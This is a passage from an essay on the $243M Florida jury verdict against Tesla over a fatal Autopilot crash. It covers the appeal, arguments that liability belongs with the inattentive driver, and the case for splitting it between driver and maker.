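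The judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. In July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the court to overturn the verdict or else cut the punitive damages to three times the compensatory award, or about $128 million (Electrek, *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*). In September the plaintiffs replied that the jury had heard enough evidence that Autopilot was defective and that Tesla had misled McGee about its safety (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). The case was still open in November, when Tesla again blamed the driver's recklessness (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). The jury applied Florida law to one crash, and other courts don't have to follow its verdict.

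### The case for holding the driver liable

McGee's conduct shows why many people would leave all the liability with a driver who ignores clear warnings. He knew that he had to watch the road, and he could have prevented the crash by looking up. One of the plaintiffs' experts accepted that he was better placed than Tesla to avoid it in the last five seconds. Making drivers pay for such lapses gives them a reason to keep watching the road, and most people would think it fair.

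The business groups also argue that a carmaker may leave a helpful feature out of future cars if adding it means adding every related safeguard or facing an enormous verdict. People would then, they say, lose technology that saves lives. This argument is weak for Level 2 steering, because IIHS has found no convincing evidence that partial automation prevents crashes. It is stronger for automatic emergency braking, which does prevent them. An association of plaintiffs' lawyers, which has a financial interest in the question just as the business groups do, predicts that liability instead encourages companies to develop safer products (Curley, 2026, *Plaintiffs Bar Says $243M Tesla Verdict Doesn't Hurt Innovation*).

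The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which also supports Tesla's appeal, argues that the company did nothing reprehensible enough to deserve punishment. A court could accept that argument and reduce the award, but still make Tesla pay its third of the compensation.

Leaving everything to the driver is hard to justify when the maker can also see that he is ignoring warnings. In three months, Autopilot shut McGee out 23 times for inattention. He often pulled over, shifted into Park and back into Drive, and resumed using Autopilot. On the final trip, it had already shut him out once and was one chime away from doing so again. Tesla recorded all of this but did not significantly restrict his use of the system. *Unsafe At Any Level* argues that a designer can be liable for failing to take a precaution if scientists already knew of a systematic link between that precaution and a kind of accident.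 Tesla had evidence about McGee himself as well as about drivers in general.

Dividing liability between the driver and the manufacturer gives each a reason to be careful. McGee bore two-thirds of the responsibility for the crash because he looked down. Tesla's third corresponds to decisions that only Tesla could make, such as whether a driver who had repeatedly ignored Autopilot's warnings could turn it back on by shifting gear.
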